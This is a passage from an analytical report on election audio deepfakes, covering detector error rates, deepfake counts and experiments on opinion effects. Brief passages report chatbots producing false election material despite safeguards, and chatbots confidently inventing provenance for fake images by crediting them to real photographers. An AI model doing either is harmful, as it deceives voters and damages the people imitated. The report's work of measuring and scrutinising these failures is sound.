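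A program that removes noise from speech had an even stronger effect, causing the detector to flag 99% of real recordings as fake. A journalist who cleaned up a muffled leak before testing it could therefore make a genuine recording look fake. The speaker's sex and region changed the results by less than three points.

Gris and colleagues tested only three detectors, and the commercial services that fact-checkers use may do better. Even so, a detector's high score on a standard benchmark is a poor guide to how well it will work on a forwarded voice note in another language.

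### Asking a chatbot

Voters who lack a forensic tool may ask a chatbot whether a recording is fake. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, used AI tools to make false election material and asked chatbots whether it was authentic. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most of the chatbots could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

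Some of the wrong answers sounded well informed. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, describes chatbots that linked fake images to supposed events and credited them to real photographers. Such answers could reassure a voter who had suspected a fake. The published examples are nearly all images, and neither account gives a separate score for audio, so the test doesn't show how often chatbots are wrong about cloned voices.

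Hidden labels might help expose fakes. Since August 2026 a California law has required AI companies to mark the images they generate with data about their origin. Norden told Hendrix that Google's Gemini then began to read such data, identified more fakes and became more cautious when it found no label. But in October *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that most other chatbots weren't checking for labels. Labels would be less useful against a determined audio forger, who can run a downloaded model that adds none, or play the clip aloud and record it again, producing a new file without the original's data.

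### Why most flagged clips can be genuine

Even a good detector can be wrong about most of the clips it flags. Suppose a fact-checking group has 1,000 clips, of which 50 are fake, and runs a detector that flags 90% of fakes (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of genuine clips (its specificity). The detector would flag 45 fakes and 95 genuine clips, so about two-thirds of the flagged clips would be genuine.

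| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fake | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Genuine | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged clips (32%) are fake, because genuine clips outnumber fakes 19 to 1 and the detector wrongly flags a small share of the genuine ones. Of the 860 clips it doesn't flag, 99.4% are genuine, compared with 95% of all the clips.

The same result follows from a short formula:

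**odds of a fake after a flag = odds before × sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)**

Here the odds that a clip is fake start at 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. A flag from the detector multiplies them by 0.90 ÷ 0.10 = 9, which gives odds of 9 to 19, or a 32% chance that the clip is fake. Based on DF-Arena-1B's results on the Brazilian speeches, a flag from it would multiply the odds by only 0.75 ÷ 0.42, or about 1.8. If 5% of clips were fake, that would raise the chance that a flagged clip is fake to about 9%.

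The starting odds that a clip is fake depend on what else a checker knows. If the clip comes from an anonymous account with a record of inventing interviews, and nobody can place the politician at the supposed meeting, the odds might be 50-50 before anyone runs the software. A flag from the 90% detector would then raise the chance of a fake to 90%. Tracing the upload and questioning witnesses therefore still matter, even though a program can return a score in seconds.

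The formula also helps with Śliż's problem. A score of 87% doesn't necessarily mean an 87% chance that the clip is fake, because the score doesn't account for how common fakes are among the clips a particular newsroom receives. A finding could instead include how often the detector wrongly flags genuine recordings of similar length and quality, if anyone has measured it.

Running more detectors helps if they make different mistakes. In the example, a flag from a second, equally accurate detector would raise the chance that the clip is fake from 32% to 81% if the two detectors' errors were independent. But if both were trained on the same datasets and are confused by the same compression, the second flag adds little. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit's rule of three is therefore a sensible way to choose clips for expert review, but it is weaker proof than three independent results would be.

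People don't seem to adjust well to how common fakes are. When Groh and colleagues secretly varied the share of fake speeches between 20% and 80%, participants who encountered more fakes were slightly less likely to call a given speech fake.

### Whether a correction undoes the damage

A correction might convince listeners that a recording is fake without restoring their opinion of the person it imitated. To test this, researchers need to compare people who heard nothing, people who heard the fake, and people who heard both the fake and the correction:

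**share repaired = (rating after correction − rating after fake) ÷ (rating without fake − rating after fake)**

Suppose a politician's average rating is 60 out of 100 among people who didn't hear the fake, 52 among those who heard only the fake, and 57 among those who heard the fake and then received a correction. The correction restores five of the eight lost points, or about 63%. If it reaches only 40% of the people who heard the fake, it restores about 25% of the points lost across that whole audience.

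Few experiments have tested whether labelling a cloned political voice as fake removes its persuasive effect, so the best guide is research on other kinds of false material. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) cites studies of AI-written text, fake news and manipulated photographs which suggest that a label may not remove the effect. Something similar could easily happen with audio, since a listener can accept that a recording is fake and still think it is the kind of thing the politician would say. The size of the effect may differ between photographs and voices, however.

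### Whether warnings make people doubt real recordings

General warnings can make people more suspicious of genuine items as well as fakes. In the experiment where Groh and colleagues didn't mention fakes, they showed half the participants an obvious deepfake at the start and the others the same video at the end. Seeing it first raised expressed suspicion of later fakes by 7.4 percentage points and of genuine items by 6.3 points. The increase for genuine items was clearly statistically significant, but the increase for fakes narrowly missed the usual threshold.

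If 50 of 1,000 clips were fake, increases of that size would mean that people suspected about four more of the fake clips and 60 more of the genuine ones. The experiment mixed text, audio and video, so the figures for recordings alone could differ.

Training has modestly improved listeners' ability to detect fake speech. Mai and colleagues played some participants five examples of synthetic speech before the test, which improved their results only slightly. In Müller's online game, which revealed the answer after every clip, accuracy was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% among people who had played more than 15. The people who played longer may also have been better from the start.

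Training people to spot fakes has had more encouraging results with images. Geissler and colleagues gave 1,200 Americans either no training or one of five kinds, including written tips, illustrated examples and a game. The training improved recognition of fake images by up to 13 points without making people more doubtful of real ones. Earlier studies they cite found that tips reduced recognition of real images, so the design of the training seems to matter.

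Training people to spot fake images can teach them to look for specific errors, such as a shadow that falls the wrong way, instead of only warning them to be careful. Audio has fewer such clues, and some of them mislead. A listener who has learned that cloned voices lack breaths may trust a fake because the forger added breaths, or reject a real interview because an editor cut them out.

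## Counts of election deepfakes and what they imply

A list of deepfakes can include only those that somebody has exposed, so counts are unreliable if the methods for exposing fakes are weak. Lists compiled by several research groups are still the main evidence on whether deepfakes have appeared in large numbers in election campaigns.

### The main counts

The German Marshall Fund (GMF), an American think tank, began tracking election deepfakes in September 2023. GMF's *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings* reports 133 cases in 30 countries, 69% of them with AI-generated audio.

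*The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), covers all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. It reports 215 incidents of generative AI use, with at least one in 80% of the countries. The total includes more than deepfakes, since about a tenth of the incidents did not involve making content.

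Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, classified 78 uses of AI that Wired had collected from elections in 2024. The Knight First Amendment Institute published the results as *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*.

Two other studies each covered a single country. *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement* (Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 231 items that appeared on social media around the 2024 US presidential election. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* used a detector on the images in 187,778 posts, instead of collecting cases that others had reported, and did not examine audio.

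| Count | Place and period | What counts as one case | How researchers found cases | Total | Share with AI audio |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---|
| GMF | Worldwide, from September 2023 | A deepfake, or a campaign of similar ones | News and fact-checks | 133 | 69% |
| IPIE | 50 countries, 2024 | A reported use of generative AI | News reports | 215 | No headline figure |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Worldwide, 2024 | A use of AI in an election | Wired's collection | 78 | No figure |
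| Postiglione and colleagues | US, May to December 2024 | An image, video or audio clip | Existing databases, fact-checks and news alerts | 231 | 10% |
| *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* | Canada, 24 to 29 April 2025 | A post whose image the detector flagged | Search of social media posts | About 11,000 | Images only |

Counts of deepfakes differ widely even for the same country's elections. GMF found 36 deepfakes related to the 2024 US elections, and Postiglione and colleagues found 231. IPIE recorded 30 American incidents, according to *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, a paper from CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups.

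Much of the difference comes from what each group treated as one case. GMF's *Spitting Images* counted several fakes as one case if they told the same story at around the same time, and it included only cases with credible press coverage or a fact-check. Postiglione and colleagues merged copies of the same fake but counted different fakes separately, even if they made the same joke.

### Why the audio share runs from 10% to 69%

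GMF's 69% includes videos with AI-generated sound. Its figures for audio (69%), video (55%) and images (20%) add up to 144%, because 44% of cases combined several media, chiefly audio and video. If every mixed case paired audio with video, the breakdown would be:

- audio alone: 69% − 44% = 25%
- video alone: 55% − 44% = 11%
- audio and video together: 44%
- images alone: 20%

These add up to exactly 100%, so the assumption is probably close to the truth. Recordings without AI video, like the Slovak clip and the Biden robocall, would then make up about a quarter of the list, or 33 cases.

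Postiglione and colleagues' 231 items consist of 169 images, 38 videos and 24 audio clips. They counted a video with both fake sound and fake pictures twice, once as a video and once as an audio sample. This has little effect on the share of fakes with AI audio, which is 10% as counted. Even if all 24 audio samples were soundtracks of videos on the list, the share would be 12% (24 of 207 separate fakes).

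Audio's share is low mainly because images make up 73% of this list but only about 20% of GMF's. Most of the images probably came from a single burst. The six busiest days, all between 14 and 20 August 2024, account for 149 of the 231 items. If all 149 were images, audio would make up 29% of the remaining 82. Anyone with an image generator can produce dozens of pictures in an afternoon, and GMF's rules might count a themed batch as one case.

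The American study also left out some likely sources of audio. It covered only social media, and its period began in May, after the Biden robocall. The researchers dropped 59 items that were no longer online, which would have included any recording that a platform had taken down. GMF, by contrast, looked for fakes that had attracted press attention, and a supposed secret recording of a party leader is more newsworthy than an obviously artificial picture.

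Neither percentage is therefore an estimate of how many election fakes use cloned voices.

### How fakes get into a database

A fake normally enters a news-based database only after someone has noticed it, doubted it and persuaded a journalist or fact-checker to write about it. Fakes in private messages are less likely to be reported. Suppose forgers release 900 fakes in private groups and 100 on public platforms, and that 2% of the private ones and 40% of the public ones reach the news. The database would contain 18 private fakes and 40 public ones. Private fakes would be 90% of all fakes but only 31% of the entries.

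GMF found that many of its cases first spread through WhatsApp groups. This shows that forgers use private groups, but not how often, because GMF's cases are only those that outsiders later noticed.

We also can't use a database to estimate how often fakes are exposed, since exposure is a condition of entry.

Language and press coverage also affect the totals. GMF concentrated on English-language media, with selected examples from elsewhere. IPIE recorded 30 incidents each in India and the US, although India has more than four times the population and its campaigns use many more languages. IPIE found only one or a few in countries such as Mozambique and Madagascar. CIVICUS mentions thinner press coverage and lower internet use as possible reasons for such low counts. Thinner coverage would mean that researchers missed fakes, while lower internet use could mean that there were fewer to find.

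Counts of election deepfakes almost certainly include the famous cases. GMF began its tracker about a month before Slovakia's election, and it describes the fake recordings from that election as among the first to receive wide coverage. Famous cases can also mislead people about when fakes appear. Seven of the nine recordings compared earlier came out within two days of a vote, but Postiglione and colleagues listed no deepfake from the week before the US election that targeted only Democrats or only Republicans. Their list consists mostly of images and may have missed some late fakes, but it suggests that release just before an election is less typical than the famous cases imply.

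Databases can also contain false entries. Kapoor and Narayanan found that Wired had listed a video as AI-generated when it featured a hired actor.

### Estimating the missing cases

Statisticians sometimes estimate how many cases two lists have both missed by looking at how much the lists overlap:

**estimated total = cases on list A × cases on list B ÷ cases on both lists**

If one list had 100 fakes, another had 80, and 40 appeared on both, the estimated total would be 100 × 80 ÷ 40 = 200. The two lists would contain 140 different fakes, leaving about 60 on neither list.

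This method works only if appearing on one list doesn't make a fake more likely to appear on the other. The election databases don't meet this condition, because GMF and Postiglione and colleagues both used Google news alerts and the AI Incident Database. A well-publicised fake would tend to be on both lists, which would inflate the overlap and make the estimated total too small. The method also can't estimate how many fakes stayed in private groups, because these could not have appeared on either list.

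A better way to study private messages would be to recruit a random sample of voters who agree to share what they receive. If a clip had reached one voter in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one recipient. Voters who agree may not be typical, though, and their friends' privacy would need protection.

### What a "harmful role" means

About 148 of IPIE's 215 incidents (69%) were "portrayed as" having a harmful role in the election, in the words of its announcement of the study (IPIE, 2025). The researchers built the database from media reports, so the figure describes how those reports presented each incident. It matches GMF's audio share by coincidence.

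Even without evidence that anyone believed a fake, a journalist might reasonably call it harmful because it was deceptive, because it humiliated someone or because an expert feared it would mislead voters. The harm category also doesn't measure reach or changed votes, so the 148 incidents could have changed thousands of votes or none.

IPIE acknowledges that generative AI's effect on a particular election is difficult to measure. CIVICUS is less careful with IPIE's data. It describes all 215 incidents as "deepfake electoral disinformation", but then reports that 38% of those involving national parties and candidates were beneficial, including some that helped with civic outreach or accessibility.

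### Searches of whole platforms

To find out how common fakes are, researchers need to know how much genuine material surrounds them. The Canadian study provides this for images. Its detector flagged 5.9% of the images posted about the election on X, Bluesky and Reddit. In a validation test it had caught 77.9% of fakes and wrongly flagged 0.8% of real images, so we can correct the estimate:

**true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (share of fakes caught − false alarm rate)**

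(5.9% − 0.8%) ÷ (77.9% − 0.8%) = 6.6%

Deepfakes received 0.5% of the views on X, and politically harmful ones received 0.1%. But realistic fakes that resembled news pictures got more views than most other political fakes. The researchers warned that a few credible fakes could still influence people, especially in close-knit communities.

A similar search for cloned voices would be much harder. The Kofi Annan Foundation's *The GenAI Factor at the Ballot Box* (2024) noted that tools for detecting fake audio and video lagged behind those for images, and that manual review was not feasible for large volumes. Even the best detector in Gris and colleagues' Brazilian test wrongly flagged so many real speeches that, in a large search, they would far outnumber the few fakes it caught.

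Platforms have more data than outsiders but have published little of it. According to CIVICUS, Meta found that AI-generated content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around the 2024 elections, and no other platform published a full account. Meta's figure suggests that AI played a small part in misinformation on Facebook and Instagram, but fact-checkers review only a selection of posts and can't inspect private WhatsApp messages.

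Some researchers have instead looked for effects by comparing election results with polls. The Munich Security Conference (2024), citing work by Britain's Alan Turing Institute, reported no clear sign from such comparisons that AI had swung an election. The institute's work dates from May 2024, before that year's British and American elections. Ordinary polls are also too imprecise to reveal anything but a large effect.

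### Kapoor and Narayanan: half the uses were not deceptive

Kapoor and Narayanan found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. The other 39 were deceptive, including four financial scams. Candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, and in 19 of these they apparently wanted to improve their materials rather than mislead anyone. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used an AI clone of his voice to speak to voters.

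This count usefully corrects headlines that treat every use of AI as an attack. But some of the non-deceptive cases were chatbots that gave wrong answers, which are not deepfakes. Kapoor and Narayanan also give no separate figure for audio. A supposedly leaked recording has its intended effect only if listeners believe it is real, so the deceptive share may well be higher among cloned voices.

Second, they estimated that each of the 39 deceptive cases, including the scams, could have been made without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars by hiring actors, video editors or Photoshop experts. For example, they thought an impersonator could have recorded the Biden robocall almost as easily. Steve Kramer paid $150 for the AI version, so he may have saved very little.

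However, AI does more for a forger than save money. A good Biden impersonator is easy to find, but there may be nobody who can imitate a provincial politician or an investigative journalist. An impersonator could also identify the forger, as Kramer's associate did, while a forger who runs a free model on a laptop needs no accomplice. The savings also grow with volume, since 1,000 different local recordings at $300 each would cost $300,000 without AI.

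Kapoor and Narayanan support their argument by comparing counts of cheapfakes and AI fakes. In the US, the News Literacy Project found seven times as many cheapfakes as AI fakes in its collection of election misinformation. An Indian fact-checking group reviewed roughly ten times as many, and in Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one. These ratios probably exaggerate the difference somewhat, because edited speeches are easier to expose than cloned private conversations. Even so, fact-checkers in Bangladesh would have to have missed a large number of AI fakes for AI fakes to outnumber cheapfakes there.

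### Simon and Altay: why more fakes need not change more votes

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that AI's influence on the 2024 elections was much smaller than predicted. They repeat the argument they made with Hugo Mercier in 2023 that attention limits misinformation more than supply does. Kapoor and Narayanan add that people look for claims that fit what they already think, so extra misinformation mostly competes for the same partisan audience.

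Messages that reach voters also may not persuade them. Simon and Altay cite a review of 40 field experiments that estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, zero effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates.

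Simon and Altay think long-standing loyalties explain much of this resistance. Many people become attached to a party early in life and interpret political news through that attachment. New information usually changes their beliefs only slightly. Fact-checks, for example, reliably correct false beliefs but have almost no effect on how people feel about a candidate or intend to vote. Creating a false belief may often have little effect on votes for the same reason.

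This argument is weakest in its comparison with advertising. Voters know that an advertisement comes from someone who wants their vote, so they can discount it. A fake recording is presented as evidence of what the candidate said, which makes it more like a scandal than an advertisement. An average effect of zero across many ordinary advertisements is therefore weak evidence of how a rare, shocking revelation would affect voters.

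The evidence also comes largely from the US, where most voters are firmly attached to one of two parties. Party loyalty may protect voters less in a country such as Slovakia, where 30% were undecided a week before the fake recording appeared. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their analysis of demand may best fit polarised, close races between parties with similar campaign resources. A very small effect could change the winner of such a race.

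### Did warnings and safeguards deter forgers?

The low counts in 2024 may have resulted from the warnings themselves. The Munich Security Conference lists measures that may have discouraged forgers, including new state laws, the charges over the New Hampshire robocall and a February 2024 agreement by technology companies to combat deceptive election content. It adds that American campaigns were wary of damaging their reputations. If these measures worked, the small number of fakes would be a reason to keep them and would not show that the original fears were baseless.

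But low counts fit this explanation and the sceptics' equally well. The best way to distinguish them is to compare places or periods with different safeguards. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) made such a comparison for state laws. The researchers ran detectors on text and images from the websites, emails and X accounts of American candidates who stood between 2023 and 2025. They compared candidates before and after their state's law took effect, and with candidates elsewhere in the same year.

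Overall, the researchers found no measurable association between the laws and the amount of AI content. Candidates for federal office used slightly less AI content when a law applied, but the researchers caution that this doesn't show the law was the cause. They also reviewed 505 X posts with images the detector had flagged, and found no disclosure of AI by either the candidates or the platform.

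This is evidence against the laws being a strong general deterrent, but it is only indirect evidence about fake recordings. Most of the laws cover deceptive content, while the study measured all AI text and images that campaigns published under their own names. An anonymous forger might fear prosecution more than a candidate with an AI-written biography does, or less if the forger doesn't expect to be caught.

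The evidence for technical safeguards is also mixed. ElevenLabs' rules did not stop Kramer's associate from cloning a president's voice. Ahmed reported that the Brennan Center, in its 2026 tests, also found significant flaws in chatbots' safeguards, though mainly with images.

Campaigns' concern for their reputations may have mattered more. According to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), campaigns spent only $50,000 on AI-generated advertisements in the 2024 US election cycle, and more than $137 million by October 2026. Cheaper and better tools must explain part of that increase, but campaigns could already afford to make short AI advertisements in 2024, so they had apparently also become less worried about what voters would think. This supports the view that the 2024 counts were low partly because of norms that could change.

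### Small groups and private channels

If misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with it, it probably converts few voters, but it could still affect turnout. A fake that makes a party's supporters angrier could bring more of them to the polls without changing anyone's preference. Simon and Altay themselves cite an eight-month advertising campaign, aimed at two million persuadable voters, that had small but detectable effects on turnout. In Slovakia, Republika missed the threshold for entering parliament by 7,296 votes, so even a small effect on one party's supporters could matter.

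Private channels could hide a fake with a small effect more easily than one with a large one. At the top of the ranges used earlier, a clip changes the votes of 2% of the people it reaches. At that rate, it would have to reach five million people to change 100,000 votes, and journalists or the person it imitated would almost certainly notice a recording that popular. Changing 2,000 votes would require reaching 100,000 people, which might be possible through private groups and voice messages. The lack of known cases is therefore much better evidence that no hidden fake has changed a large number of votes than that none has affected a very close race.

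Such effects may not have occurred. People who share a fake privately still have to compete for attention and persuade people with fixed political loyalties, as those who post it publicly do, although a message from a friend may be more persuasive than a stranger's post.

### What the newer counts add

Deepfake software has improved since the 2024 elections, so counts from that year may be out of date. Sceptics can reply that poor quality was never the main obstacle for forgers, since crude cheapfakes already found willing audiences. Researchers can at least use newer data to test whether the use of deepfakes has grown.

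Campaigns' use of AI seems to have grown. Gueorguieva and colleagues detected significantly more AI content in 2025 than in 2024 in races for state legislatures and the US House of Representatives. The level was still modest. Across the whole period, their detectors flagged 7.6% of the text samples and 6.1% of the images. The study did not test audio. Of the 129 candidates in the data who reported paying for AI tools, only four had bought software that generates images or other media, including ElevenLabs. A forger would be unlikely to declare such a purchase, and free tools don't appear in campaign accounts.

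Counts of AI advertisements rose faster. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports 164 identified by early September, up from 33 in May. Campaigns advertise more as an election approaches, so the increase doesn't measure how quickly they were switching to AI. The researchers searched for disclaimers, followed news reports and watched for artificial images in the advertisements they were already tracking. They call the total an undercount. A search for visual signs would be especially likely to miss a cloned voice over ordinary footage.

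These figures contradict any claim that AI would remain rare in campaigns. They are much weaker evidence about secretly made recordings, because the researchers examined material that campaigns and political groups had published openly. There is no comparable 2026 count of cloned voices.

CIVICUS found no comprehensive data on election deepfakes for 2025 and noted that news coverage had declined. Databases built from news reports may not make up for the missing data. As fakes become more familiar, editors may ignore a recording that would have been international news in 2023, so the number of listed cases could fall even while the number of fakes rises.

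## Experiments on whether fake recordings change political opinions

Experiments can test whether hearing a deepfake changes people's minds, which counts of deepfakes can't show. Researchers randomly choose who hears the fake, so the people who hear it and the people who don't should start with similar views of the politician. A large enough difference afterwards is probably an effect of the recording. However, few experiments have used cloned voices. Most have used videos, often with a human impersonator supplying the voice.

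### Tests with cloned voices

The closest test of an audio deepfake comes from Ireland. Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025), in *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, asked a first-year undergraduate to make political deepfakes quickly with easily available online tools. The fakes were about invented scandals involving Simon Harris, Ireland's deputy prime minister, and Mary Lou McDonald, an opposition leader. Each of the 443 participants received a fake story about one politician, as text, synthetic audio or video, and a true story about the other. For each politician, the study compared participants who received the fake story with those who received the true one.

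Hedrih (2025) reports in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters, but may not beat plain text* that the audio version reduced participants' willingness to vote for Harris by 31%, and a video made with a paid service reduced it by 23%. The fakes about McDonald had no effect on voting intentions. Murphy and colleagues put the largest drop at 20% in their own summary, so the 31% needs caution. Participants rated how far they agreed that they would vote for Harris, and a rating can fall without changing a vote, so these percentages don't show what share of his voters he lost.

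The groups were also small, with only about 55 people in each if the researchers divided participants evenly between the two politicians and four versions (text, audio and two grades of video). Chance could then explain much of the difference between the results for Harris and McDonald, or one scandal may have been worse than the other.

Hearing or seeing the fake had a clearer effect on memory. 6% of people who read the text said they remembered the invented event, compared with 14% for audio or ordinary video and 25% for the paid version. Overall, though, the deepfakes were not consistently more effective than text.

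A team at Utah Valley University tested newer tools in 2026. TechBuzz News (2026) reports that they filmed two researchers reciting the same script, then replaced one researcher's face and voice with the other's, using cheap and open-source software on an old laptop. They asked 632 Americans how they would vote on a fictional ballot initiative and showed each one a real or deepfake video arguing for or against it. The deepfakes swayed opinion as effectively as the real videos, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*.

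This experiment measured whether an argument is less persuasive when a synthetic speaker delivers it. It did not test a scandal or an imitation of a politician. It also can't establish that the real and fake videos had exactly the same effect. With about 158 people per video, a simple comparison of final votes between two groups would miss any difference smaller than about 11 percentage points. Asking people for their view beforehand makes the test more sensitive, but it could still miss a modest difference.

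### The invented Elizabeth Warren scandals

*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, by Barari, Lucas and Munger, describes the largest experiment to include audio, a survey of 5,724 Americans in the fall of 2020. Respondents scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed with real stories about the Democratic presidential primary. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a text headline or a comic skit that revealed the speaker as an impersonator. The audio clip used an impersonator's voice. Other feeds contained a real attack advertisement or nothing about a scandal.

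A professional Warren impersonator performed several scripts in a kitchen like the one in Warren's campaign videos. The researchers based the scripts on Democrats' past open-microphone embarrassments and on Warren's way of speaking. AI altered the video, but the audio was a cheapfake because it was just the impersonator's voice.

The audio deceived 44% of those who heard it, compared with 42% for video and for text, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper, quoted by Nieman Lab, gives slightly higher figures and adds that 30% leaned towards thinking the skit was real. Since the skit gave away the impersonation, some respondents were probably guessing or paying little attention. The other belief rates may therefore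 overstate how many people the fakes convinced.

Respondents also rated their feelings towards Warren from 0 to 100. In the earlier version, the video lowered the average rating by 4.5 points compared with seeing no scandal, with a 95% interval of about 1.3 to 7.7. It lowered the rating by 2.6 points more than the audio did and 2.9 points more than the headline, though neither difference was statistically significant. Subtraction gives the separate effect of audio:

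**4.53 − 2.64 = 1.89 points**

If this estimate is about as precise as the one for video, its 95% interval runs from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 1.3, so the fake audio may not have harmed Warren. Even the video was not significantly more damaging than the attack advertisement.

Republicans were more likely than Democrats to believe the scandals, but few of them would have voted for Warren anyway.

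### How much the voice adds to the accusation

A fake recording combines an accusation with the sound of the politician apparently confirming it. To separate the two, we need a group that reads the same accusation:

**effect of the recording = effect of the accusation + added effect of hearing it**

In the Warren experiment, the headline accounted for 1.6 points (4.53 − 2.94 = 1.59) of the 1.9-point drop, so most of the damage came from the accusation. The other 0.3 points could easily be zero, since the uncertainty is about three points in either direction.

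That comparison may overstate how persuasive fake text usually is. The headline looked like a news story, and a forger can't usually get a news organisation to print an invented quotation. An anonymous post claiming Warren said something would presumably persuade fewer people. A recording looks like evidence, which also gives politicians and journalists a reason to share it. An experiment can't measure this added reach if the researchers choose who hears each version.

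Neither the Irish nor the Warren experiment had a group that heard the same words from a human impersonator instead of a clone. Researchers would need that comparison to isolate what AI adds.

In *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation* (2024), Michael Hameleers compared the credibility of deepfakes, which are made with AI, and cheapfakes, which are made with simpler tools. According to CIVICUS, Dutch participants saw manipulated videos in which a conservative politician seemed to make a radical anti-immigration speech. They found the videos no more credible than the same message in text, and the deepfakes less credible than the cheapfakes. But he tested the two kinds of video in separate experiments, so differences between the participants might explain some of the gap. The result for deepfakes may not apply to audio, which can't be given away by a badly animated mouth.

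An Austrian experiment found that the fake itself played a larger role. In spring 2023, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (*Beyond Credibility*, 2025) showed each of 802 people one of four versions of a Facebook post about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Three versions had a caption falsely claiming that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine. One kept the genuine video, another spliced in her real words from other interviews, and the third was a deepfake with a voice imitator.

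| Version | Rating of her integrity, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---:|
| Genuine video and accurate caption | 4.06 |
| Genuine video and false caption | 3.85 |
| Spliced audio and false caption | 3.75 |
| Deepfake and false caption | 3.54 |

The false caption alone accounts for 0.21 points of the deepfake's 0.52-point loss, and the deepfake itself accounts for the other 0.31. Only the full 0.52-point loss was statistically significant, with an interval of 0.06 to 0.98, so this split is very uncertain. The spliced version, which used only von der Leyen's real voice, created at least as strong a false belief about her refugee policy as the deepfake did.

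### A five-second joke aimed at Christians

In *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?* (2020), Dobber, Metoui and colleagues tested whether a fake does more damage if it reaches the people it would offend most. They made a video in which a leading Dutch Christian Democrat seems to joke about the crucifixion. The fake part lasted five seconds. A text-to-speech model trained on about twelve hours of his speech produced the voice, and a second program matched his lips to it.

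In October 2019, 278 people watched either the fake or the genuine clip. Their average rating of the politician was 4.31 out of 7 after the fake and 4.62 after the genuine clip, a difference of 0.31 points (95% interval about 0.06 to 0.56). Ratings of his party did not differ significantly.

The researchers had expected Christians to react most strongly, but the drop was significant only among non-religious participants. They then looked at very religious Christians who had previously voted for the party. The 14 who saw the fake gave the politician an average score of 4.72, compared with 5.43 among the 10 who saw the genuine clip. Those who saw the fake also rated the party lower. The researchers counted both results as significant using one-sided tests, which test for an effect in only one direction. With the usual two-sided test, the result for the politician would have a p-value of about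 0.08, above the standard threshold. This is weak evidence that targeting works, because the comparison included only 24 people and was made after the broader one found no significant drop among Christians.

As a group, past voters for the party rated the politician almost the same after the fake (4.89) as after the genuine clip (4.95). Nearly all of the drop in ratings came from people who hadn't voted for the party in the previous five years, so the party had few votes to lose among them.

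Dobber and colleagues used a synthetic voice, so their experiment is more relevant to audio deepfakes than those with impersonators. However, participants also saw the politician's face and read subtitles. The genuine clip did not contain the joke, so the 0.31 points reflect both the joke and its delivery.

The next table shows each loss as a percentage of the full range of its rating scale. The intervals for Warren's audio and headline are based on the assumption that those estimates are as precise as the one for the video.

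| Fake | Voice | Loss | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Warren headline | None | 1.6% | −1.6% to 4.8% |
| Warren audio | Impersonator | 1.9% | −1.3% to 5.1% |
| Warren video | Impersonator | 4.5% | 1.3% to 7.7% |
| Dutch politician, video | Synthetic | 5.2% | 1.1% to 9.2% |
| Von der Leyen, video | Impersonator | 8.7% | 1.0% to 16.3% |

The estimates are larger for video than for audio, but the intervals overlap heavily. The studies also used different scandals and comparison groups, so the difference doesn't establish that video is more harmful.

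### How long the damage lasts

A fake released months before an election matters only if its effect lasts until the vote. Hameleers and three colleagues studied how long such effects last in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). In 2021 they surveyed more than 3,000 Americans and Dutch people three times within a week. The American fake made Representative Nancy Pelosi seem to sympathise with the Capitol rioters, and the Dutch one made the moderate politician Sybrand Buma seem to give an extremist anti-immigrant speech. Voice actors imitated both politicians.

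*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the damage to politicians' reputations had largely faded by the end of the week. Seeing the video twice increased the damage among Americans. Fact-checks made people less likely to believe the videos but did not restore the politicians' reputations.

Participants found the fakes much less believable than genuine speeches but still thought less of the politicians afterwards. In another experiment, *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies*, implausible deepfakes were less credible than plausible ones but discredited the politician more. How believable a deepfake is therefore doesn't fully predict how much harm it does. Some participants may have half believed the fake, while others may have associated the politician with something unpleasant for a while.

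Opinions of Pelosi and Buma fell most among their own supporters, whereas the crucifixion joke barely affected the Christian Democrats' past voters. This may be because supporters can excuse a clumsy joke more easily than a speech that contradicts what they like about a politician. The difference matters for elections because a politician can lose supporters' votes.

Murphy and colleagues also questioned 300 people again a week after the first experiment and found no lasting changes in beliefs or memories. But they had already told participants which stories were fake, so the follow-up shows that the explanation worked but gives little evidence of how quickly the effect would fade without one.

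### From a lower rating to lost votes

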